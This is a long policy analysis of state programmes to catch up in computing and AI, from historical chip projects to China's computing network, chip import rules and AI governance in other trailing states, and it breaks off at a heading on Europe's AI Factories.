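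Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, describes with some amusement how members of what he calls the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another at the final evaluation workshop to praise the project and urge two MITI officials to extend the life of its institute. The project was by then in an extra year for finishing and evaluating the work, and it closed in March 1993.

MITI's chip project did much better than the Fifth Generation because the chip makers knew what they had to build, while the Fifth Generation's engineers were guessing what customers would want ten years later. Funding does not explain the difference, since MITI put about 7 billion yen a year into chips and more than 5 billion a year into the Fifth Generation.

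### South Korea's memory chips

In the mid-1980s, American and Japanese firms were guarding their technology closely, and South Korea's chip companies petitioned their government for help, according to Joo's *The Case Study on Joint R&D of 4M DRAM Technology in Korea* (2019). In the resulting programme, which ran from October 1986 to March 1989, a state laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), led Samsung, Goldstar, Hyundai and university researchers in developing a four-megabit chip of DRAM, the main type of working memory in a computer. The chip's features were 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre wide. Samsung had already developed two earlier generations of DRAM, according to K-Developedia, a Korean development archive, so the state did not create the industry.

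ETRI explains that memory chips quadrupled in capacity about every three years, and each generation stopped selling after five or six. A company copying the current chip would finish as its market was disappearing, so the Koreans aimed at the next one. ETRI (2015) says they finished the four-megabit chip slightly before the advanced countries. The laboratory was judging its own work, but the market results are not in doubt. Samsung became the largest memory producer in 1993, and South Korea overtook Japan six years later, as Shin (2015) notes. Kim describes Korean firms as reaching the frontier in only a small range of products.

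### What separated success from failure

Every programme had a moving target, so a fixed target cannot explain why some succeeded. Memory chips improved quickly but predictably, so an engineer in 1986 knew roughly what the industry would be selling in 1989. Soviet designers could not see ahead in this way because IBM decided what came next. By 1973, when the first Ryads were coming off the production line, IBM had already introduced the System/370.

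The Japanese and South Korean programmes also shared research without sharing a product. Several companies used the results to make competing chips and sold them on the world market, where customers could go elsewhere. In France the government was a major customer of CII, the firm it had created. This protected CII from such competition. Soviet users had little choice, and the Ryad closest in power to an older Soviet computer, the Minsk-32, was going to cost them nearly twice as much.

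Some programmes were easier to end than others. The VLSI project was short, and South Korea's first joint project lasted two and a half years, although others followed for later generations of chip. The Fifth Generation project failed, but the failure was limited because officials were able to close it despite its admirers' objections. The Soviet government missed its first target by more than 85% but continued with a second series. By then it had good reason to continue, because users were building up software that ran only on compatible machines.

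These are five or six cases, and both clear successes are in chips, so the product may have mattered more than the policy. Shin argues that memory, the most capital-intensive part of the industry, offered latecomers different opportunities from design-intensive products such as microprocessors. The same government methods might have failed with those products.

### Frey's thesis and its main weakness

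The Oxford economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that centralised bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technology, while decentralised systems are good at pioneering. In his view, a country that catches up under a centralised system has to decentralise or stagnate. Frey argues from history, but the growth models of Acemoglu and Zilibotti imply much the same.

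Japan is Frey's most persuasive case. By 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, thanks to close coordination between manufacturers and suppliers. About two-thirds of Japanese research spending went on improving processes rather than on new products. When the important innovations moved to software, the same close ties kept newcomers out. In the United States, competition authorities had forced IBM to sell its software separately from its hardware, which made room for start-ups. Frey thinks AI faces the same danger. He criticises the belief that AI is best left to a few national champions, and he sees both China and the United States becoming more centralised or concentrated.

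Ryad is hard to reconcile with Frey's explanation of Soviet failure. Frey argues that planners could manage standardised operations but faltered when technology was uncertain, because they had no benchmark for judging their factories. Ryad was pure catch-up and should have suited central planning, since it copied a finished product, the System/360, with the manuals to hand. Its planners also had an excellent benchmark, because a second-hand System/360 was running in their lead institute from 1971.

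Frey could reply that computers were changing too fast to count as accessible technology, but the thesis would then need a way to tell in advance which technologies are accessible. Otherwise, any failed attempt at catch-up could be relabelled as a failure at the frontier. Waber's reader review, *A Decent Book that Could Have Been Great*, makes a similar complaint about Frey's longer book on the subject, which uses cartels to explain both why German industry grew quickly in the nineteenth century and why American industry did not.

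The word "centralised" is also too broad. The Soviet state owned its whole computing industry but could not make its institutes work together. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, owned none of the five companies in the VLSI project and paid less than half the cost, yet it coordinated them well for four years. If centralisation helped Japan catch up, it was a kind that left rival firms to run production, set prices and provide most of the money.

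## Who decides AI policy in trailing states

The official behind Ryad could not get a few Moscow institutes to merge, although the Soviet state owned all of them. Governments that plan for AI face a similar difficulty. Setting the goals, finding the money, settling quarrels between ministries and carrying out the plan are usually the jobs of different people. A government can look highly centralised because one office publishes the national AI plan, even though another ministry or a provincial treasury controls the money for it, or the money does not exist.

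### China's Party commissions and cabinet

In China the Communist Party and the government are parallel hierarchies, with the Party senior. At the top are the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of men who run the country, and the Party's central commissions, each a committee of senior leaders responsible for one subject. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan describes what each Party and government body does and warns that outsiders can only make informed guesses about the rivalries between them.

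The commissions have grown stronger under Xi Jinping. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes how he upgraded several looser "leading groups" in 2018 into standing commissions with permanent offices. In 2023 he added commissions for finance and for science and technology.

A commission's office is often part of a body that also does ordinary government work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI models, is also the office of the cyberspace commission, chaired by Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi. The science ministry houses the office of the science and technology commission. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, directs that commission, according to People's Daily's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). The science minister runs the office,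 so he works for both a Party commission and the cabinet.

The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks below the Party bodies and is led by Premier Li Qiang. It issues the major development plans, such as the national AI plan of 2017. Ministries and agencies write almost all the binding rules, and Sheehan notes that the leaders above them give direction and approval but seldom deal with the detail.

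### The planning commission as coordinator

From 2017 to early 2020, the science ministry was China's main agency for AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, towards the end of China's long crackdown on its technology companies. The gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders, who decided to put more weight on development. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie reports that they asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy and has considerable power over funding, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries.

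The leadership never announced this. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's deputy heads leads a working group of ministries, but he could not confirm it and does not know how well the ministries coordinate. The visible evidence is indirect. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second signatory on important AI rules. That year a new National Data Administration under the NDRC took over some of the CAC's power over data. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a compromise.

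A later dispute also seems to have ended in a compromise. In 2024 some Chinese experts pressed the government to set up an AI safety institute, partly so that China could join an international network of such institutes. Several agencies competed to run it. The government instead created an association of existing organisations. Sheehan's contacts say the association is under the NDRC, but it is unclear whether it has any power that its members lacked. China still has no agency with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

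Disputes that the NDRC cannot settle must go to a higher authority. The NDRC has ties to Li Qiang, Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng, a vice-premier who used to run it. Sheehan is unsure whether these ties give the NDRC more influence than other ministries or mean that it has to please several people who disagree.

### AI Plus

The State Council (2025) issued its AI Plus plan to all provincial governments and ministries in August 2025. The plan aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in the policy journal American Affairs, describes the 2027 target as 70% integration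 of AI into six areas, which would be far more ambitious. The State Council did not define the penetration rate, so officials have some freedom to decide when they have met the target.

The plan assigns responsibilities in one short passage at the end. The NDRC coordinates, and all regions and departments adapt the plan to their own conditions. The State Council also called for more public finance and long-term investment but did not specify an amount.

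Ministries then write more specific plans. The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies, including the CAC and the NDRC, jointly issued the one for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Its targets for 2027 include 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects, according to American Affairs, which treats these numbers as signals of priority, with local officials filling in the details. Shanghai, for instance, has a plan for "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world (Kong and Li, 2026, *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*).

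### The Five-Year Plan

The Party comes first in China's economic planning too. Its leadership issued recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025. The NDRC did most of the drafting after consulting ministries, local governments and companies, according to the consultancy Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026). The legislature approved the plan in March 2026. Under the plan's closing passage, as translated by EUCLERA, the State Council proposes any later change, the Party's Central Committee approves it, and only then does the legislature's standing committee examine it.

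In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa points out that the plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. The plan is much vaguer about who makes decisions. Ben Murphy, another contributor, gives the example of a promise to open data from state-funded research to companies. The plan does not specify who chooses the companies or how much data they get. It is firmer on data centres, and Kendra Schaefer reads it as reasserting central authority over where they go.

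Murphy also finds that the plan gives companies a larger role in national technology decisions. Leading firms on state-funded projects are to have more freedom over their methods, partners and spending. He notes the irony of a Five-Year Plan, a format left over from Stalinist planning, giving firms this freedom. The change fits the growth model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which a country near the frontier gains from giving its most capable firms more freedom.

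### Where local governments compete

The Party centre has taken control of strategy, but DiPippo and colleagues find that local governments still carry it out. A city's development and reform commission shares the NDRC's name but answers mainly to the city government. Local officials win promotion chiefly through visible economic activity, so they have good reason to start their own AI projects even when a neighbouring province already has similar ones. In July 2025 Xi complained that officials kept proposing AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?"

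China's regional governments compete with one another to develop AI. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all aim for "global AI competitiveness" in their five-year plans, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) reports that more than thirty provincial governments finance favoured AI companies, some of them based in other provinces. Anhui province's AI plan gives competition between regions as the reason for investing, rather than national security or directives from the central government. Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) reports that some towns and counties have won new data centres over major cities.

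The central government designed part of this contest, so not all of it is disobedience. The National AI Industry Investment Fund started with 60 billion yuan, or $8.2 billion. According to American Affairs, provinces usually have to commit their own money to get a share of national capital, and officials who have done so want results to show for it. Cities also outbid one another with vouchers that pay part of a developer's computing bill. A governor who neglected AI would be ignoring the central government's clearest signal. Provinces are less obedient about avoiding duplication, because that means losing projects.

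Local governments sometimes move first. The chronology in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) begins in 2020, when Beijing's municipal government helped to found an institute for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. The city adopted measures to promote AGI in 2023, and Anhui had a three-year AGI plan that year. National plans mentioned AGI explicitly only later, and the Five-Year Plan just calls for exploring it. But the national government was involved from the start, since the science and education ministries backed the Beijing institute, and Johnson argues that China's technology planning is increasingly centralised.

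The central authorities have become more worried about waste. UDN's *中國人工智慧熱潮 黨媒：地方跟風布局值得警惕*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a commentary in the Party's Economic Daily that criticised places for starting AI projects because others have, and officials for treating a quick launch as an achievement. UDN compares this with the electric-car boom, in which the carmaker Neta opened factories in several places with local subsidies and then lost 18.3 billion yuan in three years.

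Xi warned against blind competition in October 2026, during a visit to a data-centre hub in Inner Mongolia. A month later the Central Party School's newspaper criticised companies backed by local governments for buying weak AI chips without checking what customers needed, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). If their computing centres stand idle, much of the loss will fall on local state-owned capital.

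Beijing can send auditors and inspection teams, and it can prosecute officials for corruption. It also has rules against local favouritism, but DiPippo and colleagues note that local officials are still the ones who enforce them. The same researchers find that tighter local budgets have reduced subsidies since about 2022. Lack of money may slow the race more than Xi's warnings have.

### Bodies under a head of government

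Other trailing states have simpler chains of authority, commonly with a committee under the prime minister or president. Japan has one of the fullest versions. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and every other minister belongs to. The headquarters drafts a national AI plan for the Cabinet to adopt. It can ask ministries and local governments to cooperate, but the act sets no penalty for refusing.

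Japan's AI headquarters has no fund of its own, and ministries still request money for AI from the Ministry of Finance, as they do for everything else. Its members are the whole Cabinet, so it adds attention and staff more than power. Japanese cabinets decide unanimously by convention, so a prime minister has to persuade or dismiss a minister who objects.

South Korea's president chairs a similar committee, which began under a presidential decree in 2024 and now has its legal basis in the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. The science ministry writes a plan every three years, and the committee deliberates and votes on it. The government budgeted about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI in 2026. Ministries, not the committee, spend that money.

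The United Kingdom announced a Cabinet committee on AI in November 2026. Such committees have no basis in statute, because a prime minister creates them, picks their members and can abolish them. But their decisions bind every minister, under the convention that the government acts as one, so the AI committee has more power to overrule a ministry than its informal status suggests. It will probably have less power over money, which the Treasury controls.

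### India's ministry mission

India put a single ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, in charge of AI policy. In March 2024 the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The ministry runs the mission through a division of a company it controls. The mission's legal basis is a Cabinet decision rather than an act of parliament.

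This gives the ministry a budget line for paying suppliers and developers, which Japan's headquarters lacks. The ministry has no power to direct the health or agriculture ministries, which can run their own AI projects. Approval of the mission's total budget also doesn't guarantee the money. India's budget papers first gave the mission about 552 crore rupees for the year to March 2025, but the finance ministry later cut this to 173 crore, less than a third of the original amount, although the mission's authority had not changed.

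### Small circles and state funds in the Gulf

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the people who set AI goals also control the money. The UAE has had a federal minister for AI since 2017, but the larger sums are in Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates. Its ruler created an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council by law in January 2024. The council's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the ruler's brother and the country's national security adviser. He also chairs the AI company G42 and MGX, an investment company that G42 founded in 2024 with Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund.

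A royal order created the Saudi Data and AI Authority in 2019. The authority reports to the prime minister, who since 2022 has been Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. He also chairs the Public Investment Fund, the state fund that owns the AI company Humain.

Such governments can decide quickly because the same man is both planner and financier, but nobody independent can refuse a bad project. Parliaments and finance ministries in Japan and India delay good programmes, but they also stop some poor ones. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the Gulf states are funding good or poor programmes, because the state funds do not have to defend each investment in a public budget.

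### Israel's directorate

Israel has a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, headed by Erez Askal. In *Israel must build own AI infrastructure or risk dependence on foreign tech*, Wrobel reports Askal's argument for domestic AI at a 2026 conference in Tel Aviv. Askal expects AI to run energy, water and hospitals within five to seven years, and he argues that a country without its own AI will have no control over itself. Washington's restriction on Anthropic's strongest models in June had made the risk of losing access concrete. He also thinks that Israel cannot count on lasting access to American or Chinese models, and that foreign companies have interests of their own.

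He therefore wants Israel to invest in energy, computing power, a national model, quantum computing and worker training. The target is about 300,000 AI chips, with roughly 100,000 for universities, government, defence and start-ups, and the other 200,000 for technology companies and data centres in Israel. Askal estimates that AI infrastructure, data centres and chip factories need about two gigawatts of electricity, compared with a current capacity of about 1.5.

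At the same conference, Michael Kagan, Nvidia's chief technology officer, ranked Israel among the three countries at the frontier of AI. He had chip design in mind, and many of Nvidia's designers do work in Israel. But Israel has no frontier AI developer. Nvidia would also be an obvious supplier of the 300,000 chips.

The plan would cost an estimated $2 billion to $5 billion a year, and the government has not committed any of it. If each chip costs $40,000 with its share of the servers and networking, which is a rough assumption, 300,000 of them would cost $12 billion. That would use the plan's whole budget for about two and a half years at the upper estimate or six years at the lower one, leaving nothing for power stations or training models. If private companies buy the 200,000 chips meant for them, the remaining 100,000 would cost about $4 billion. Askal also hopes to share the work with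 allies that face similar problems.

### Authority on paper and control of money

Askal has a national strategy and an office close to the prime minister, but he cannot order chips until he gets a budget. The city government of Hangzhou, in eastern China, has no authority over national AI policy, but it offers computing vouchers worth up to $1.1 million each, which gives developers a direct reason to work there.

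Formal authority matters most for decisions that cost the government little, such as banning a foreign model from public offices or making ministries share data. A committee under a prime minister can settle these quickly. Chips, data centres and national models require large payments over several years, and a body that does not control that money has to keep persuading the people who do. The NDRC is unusual among coordinating bodies because it also influences funding. Even so, it has not stopped provinces from spending their own money on the same projects as their neighbours.

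## How China pools computing power, chips and data

China's planning commission, the NDRC, is trying to connect the data centres that rival provinces keep building. Its national integrated computing network would let a company in Shanghai run a job on idle machines in Inner Mongolia without needing to know where they are, much as it uses electricity from a distant power station. The central government also decides which foreign chips enter the country, and cities pay part of developers' computing bills. China has also had a state-owned company for data since October 2026.

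### Data centres in the west, customers in the east

In February 2022 China's government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme that steers where data centres are built. Planning began in 2021, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a policy brief from the German research institute MERICS. Most of China's thousand or so AI companies are in the east, according to Digital China Summit (2026), but land and power cost less in the windy, sunny west. The programme has eight hubs, five of them in the west, and ten clusters of data centres.

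Data centres in Inner Mongolia, the showpiece of this effort, pay about 0.33 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, against 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai, says a China Mobile manager in Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. The low price is not due to subsidies alone, since one project sends wind and solar power to a computing cluster without using the public grid. Elsewhere, the city of Jiujiang in Jiangxi province offers electricity rewards on top of computing subsidies, Zhang and Xu (2026) report.

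A data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts would save about 380 million yuan ($55 million) a year on electricity by moving from the Beijing area to Inner Mongolia. Filling it with chips could cost $2 billion to $3 billion, at roughly $40,000 per installed chip, so cheap power helps but is unlikely to determine a developer's choice of location.

ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* argues that the planners had an incomplete theory of data-centre economics. In 2022 the east had 80% of the country's compute and the west 70% of its renewable energy, so moving data centres west looked like the obvious choice. CGTN (2026) reports that by March 2026 the eight hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity, but three of the hubs are in the east, so this doesn't show that the work moved west. Inner Mongolia, the western hub closest to Beijing, has about a seventh of the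 national total. Its location probably matters as much as the price of its electricity.

### Links and scheduling

The network delay between Inner Mongolia and Beijing is at most 5 milliseconds, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Chatbot users would not notice a delay that short. Training is harder to spread across distant data centres because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, and the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre, thousands of times longer than it takes to cross a building.

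Copying the data is less of a problem. At 400 gigabits per second, one of the speeds the government wants for new main lines, 10 terabytes of text would take just over three minutes and a petabyte of video about five and a half hours.

Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at a state-backed networking laboratory in Nanjing, thinks better networks can partly make up for weak chips. In an article for the Party journal Qiushi, translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, he writes that a traditional network loses half its transmission efficiency once more than 0.5% of data packets go missing. He also cites Chinese tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site. That would be impressive if it held for runs on tens of thousands of chips, but Liu's laboratory works on such networks, which gives him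 an incentive to be optimistic.

The scheduling platform assigns jobs to machines. Data centres report to it what chips they have and how busy they are. When a customer submits a job, the platform finds suitable free machines, and the network carries the data there and returns the results. A node of the national supercomputing internet, a related system, already works this way in Zhengzhou, in central China. Its operator told Guiyang Daily in July 2026 that scheduling across centres had raised the use of its pooled machines from under 50% to full. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked this, and its customers may be unusually easy to serve. Huanqiu mentions a small weather-forecasting firm and a laboratory that screens antibody drugs, and some of that work can run at any centre with spare capacity.

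Mixed hardware makes it harder to match customers with spare computing power. Software written for Nvidia's chips needs adapting before it runs on Huawei's, so no platform can treat all the country's machines as one computer. The Tom's Hardware article *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* suggests that the government may have to let customers choose their hardware, which would help to fill the Nvidia clusters but might do little for the Huawei ones.

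### What is running and what is planned

Chinese officials measure AI computing power in PFLOPS. One PFLOPS is 10^15 calculations per second, roughly the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. China had 2.59 million PFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper.

A trial platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which China Daily (2026) describes, can monitor much more of China's computing power than it can schedule. In March 2026 it was monitoring 1.37 million of 1.88 million PFLOPS. At the end of 2025 it could schedule only 110,000 of 1.59 million PFLOPS, or about 7%, according to an official report in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

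More than 70 main lines connect hubs to the regions that use them. Xinhua reports that a national computing marketplace has over 10,000 business customers and 200 suppliers. The Zhengzhou node can offer customers more than 100,000 AI chips, according to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026).

China plans a single national scheduler for computing power but does not have one yet. In November 2026 the NDRC and two other agencies promised to establish it as part of a roadmap to 2030 that also covers faster links and clusters of more than 10,000 chips (Global Times, *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks*, 2026). MERICS notes that the authorities originally wanted the network running by 2025.

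Rivalry between ministries may explain part of the delay. Under a January notice, the industry ministry's own monitoring system is due to cover all 31 provinces by the end of 2026. The ministry's action plan for linking computing centres aims to connect most public computing power through common standards by 2028. Cities are building platforms too. Chongqing's June 2026 plan draws on data centres in Xinjiang and aims for 100,000 schedulable PFLOPS by 2027, nearly as much as the national trial had at the end of 2025. Pooling is meant to reduce duplication, yet it now involves several schedulers, which may eventually connect.

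In Shanghai, at least, owners of computing power seem to join the city's scheduling system by agreement rather than by order. In a notice, the city's data bureau invites suppliers to add their machines, report the machines' type and scale, and in most cases stay for at least a year. The state can therefore see most of China's AI compute but directs little of it. That could change if state companies come to run most of the data centres, as the NDRC intends.

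### The $295 billion plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on the network over five years. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) summarises the terms. Most of the money would come from government debt, including ultra-long-term special bonds, and from state funds for strategic industries, with the rest from bank loans and private capital. The state telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and connect them into a single grid by 2028. Domestic suppliers such as Huawei would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the AI chips. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was at an early stage and could change.

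*China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, points out that officials gave the same figure in January 2025, when they launched guidelines on data infrastructure, which they projected would lead to about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. It also calls the sum "peanuts" next to American spending.

Trivium is right about the size of the figure but a little too critical of the news. A projection of total investment is less definite than a plan for the state to borrow and spend, and the 80% rule matters more to Chinese developers than the headline figure does.

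The plan works out at about $59 billion a year. In October 2026 Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together that is roughly $740 billion, more than twelve times the plan's annual figure. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses.

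The Chinese figure leaves out private spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and data centres are cheaper to build in China. A broader official figure followed in July, when the NDRC said it expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). That is about $118 billion a year, a sixth of what the four American companies spend.

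### Vouchers for computing time

The NDRC encouraged cities to issue computing vouchers in December 2023, and local governments typically cover 30 to 60% of the cost of renting machines, according to American Affairs. Shanghai covers up to 80% of the cost for training. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has less to spend: 50 million yuan ($7 million) a year for vouchers, alongside a 3 billion yuan technology fund.

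Beijing's city government uses vouchers to favour Chinese chips. It refunds 40% of a developer's bill for domestic compute and 30% for foreign compute, so a bill of 10 million yuan falls to 6 million for domestic machines or 7 million for foreign ones. Foreign machines are still the better buy if they do more than a sixth more work for the same list price, so the voucher will sway only developers who saw little difference in value between the two.

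Vouchers work best where machines are idle, because they bring in customers who would otherwise stay away. They do much less where good chips are scarce, because city subsidies then mostly help developers outbid one another, and chip owners can raise their prices.

### Who may buy Nvidia chips

In August 2025 Beijing told data centres to buy at least half of their chips from domestic suppliers. By November it had tightened the rules further by banning foreign chips from state-funded projects, and officials had reportedly told projects less than 30% complete to remove any already installed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (2026).

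In December 2025 President Trump reversed course and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January Chinese officials responded by telling some technology companies to buy it only when "necessary", without defining the word. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes the vagueness as probably deliberate, because it let officials loosen the rule if Chinese AI models fell too far behind. Chinese officials also considered requiring every H200 buyer to take a quota of domestic chips.

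Informal pressure went further than the written rules. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by UDN, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI users that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor.

In July officials reportedly told leading companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese chips to run finished models where possible. This division is sensible because running a model needs fewer chips working together than training one does. The first deliveries came in August under case-by-case import licences. But James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland.

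By early November several big internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the Hong Kong stockpile would add almost a quarter to China's official computing total. Inside China, the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000).

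Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China without explaining why, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. Export controls still deny China the best American chips, but the shortage of H200s in late 2026 was largely Beijing's choice. The government has accepted slower progress in AI models now to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers.

### The National Data Group

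On 20 October 2026 the government inaugurated China National Data Group in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. It is the hundredth company that the central government administers directly, according to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*. The National Data Administration, a government agency, will keep writing the rules. The company is to run the commercial side, combining data from different industries and regions and developing services that use it. State telecom and power companies are backing it, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*.

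Inc. Russia pointed out that the company had announced no projects or budget when it opened. It could help developers that want factory or transport records and cannot get them from dozens of separate owners. But those owners need a reason to share, and a hospital or a provincial agency may see only the risk of a leak. Data centres present a similar difficulty, because their decision to join the scheduler also depends largely on whether it pays.

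### Idle machines and too few chips

China has idle data centres and a shortage of compute at the same time. Dagong, a Chinese credit-rating agency, blames low utilisation, mixed chips that are hard to manage together, and a mismatch between regions. Developers want large clusters of good chips, so a small centre with weak chips is not useful to them even when it is empty. State companies and agencies add to the waste because they have long preferred their own machines to rented ones. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina, cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 28% in China, compared with 60% in the United States.

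Pooling can recover some of this idle capacity, but its benefit to frontier models is limited. The Institute for Progress projects a 13-month American lead, based on four doublings of compute. If pooling doubled the useful output of every machine in China, and each doubling counts equally, China would gain about three months. The real gain would be smaller, because most idle machines could not take part in a large training run.

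More chips would help China more than pooling does, but its factories cannot yet make enough of them. SMIC, the country's main chip manufacturer, was using more than 93% of the capacity of its most advanced stable production line in mid-2026. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025 and expects to ship about 1.5 million in 2026, still well short of demand. The best Nvidia chips have about four times the computing power of Huawei's best.

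AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory next to the processor. No Chinese company was making it in volume by late November 2026, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026).

The 80% rule could worsen the chip shortage for private developers. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that domestic suppliers will meet about 76% of Chinese demand for AI chips in 2030, two years after the national grid is due. The grid could still meet the rule because it is only part of the market, but it would take domestic chips that Alibaba or DeepSeek might have bought.

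Industry figures disagree about how far China trails in data-centre chips. Chinese chip executives have conceded a gap of five to ten years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that domestic chips trail by only two years and that manufacturing capacity is the one real constraint, which he expects to ease in about five years.

Chinese developers are still short of computing power. In December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it. China Securities Journal quoted Tencent's president as saying that the company's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because it could not buy enough chips.

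### Models trained on Chinese chips

Some Chinese developers now train large models without Nvidia chips. In early December 2026 China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model trained entirely on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips with Huawei's software. Engineers from both companies adapted the model's design to the chips, which have strong overall computing power but are weaker at some kinds of calculation. Global Times reports that this and other tuning raised training speed by 15 to 30%. In June the delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips.

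These achievements weaken the claim that Chinese chips are good only for running models, but they are less persuasive as evidence that the chips are ready to train frontier models. China Telecom is a state company that would operate much of the national network, so it has reasons to use Huawei chips even if they slow its work. DeepSeek, which had more to lose, eventually went back to Nvidia for training after officials steered it towards Huawei hardware, although it worked closely with Huawei on running its V4 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

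## How smaller states obtain and ration computing power

China can fall back on Huawei when it runs short of Nvidia chips. Smaller states have no such company, so they buy almost all their AI chips from American firms, and the number they get depends on their budgets and on what the US government allows. Their governments have to decide both how to get computing power and who can use it. They can own a supercomputer, subsidise private companies to rent out theirs cheaply, or host data centres for foreign customers. Access can then be decided by a panel of scientists, entry rules, prices or an official.

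### How many governments are trying

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects since 2023 that aim to make a country more self-reliant in AI. It sorts them into infrastructure (data centres and schemes that give out compute), models and data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 41 in the first half of 2026, and 80% of those were for infrastructure. India has the most projects, with eleven.

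The index counts projects regardless of size, so a regional language model and a billion-dollar data centre each add one to the total. Some are not yet running, and forty per cent of the countries have only one project. The index is good evidence that governments want their own AI, but weaker evidence that they are getting it.

### Europe's AI Factories and gigafactories

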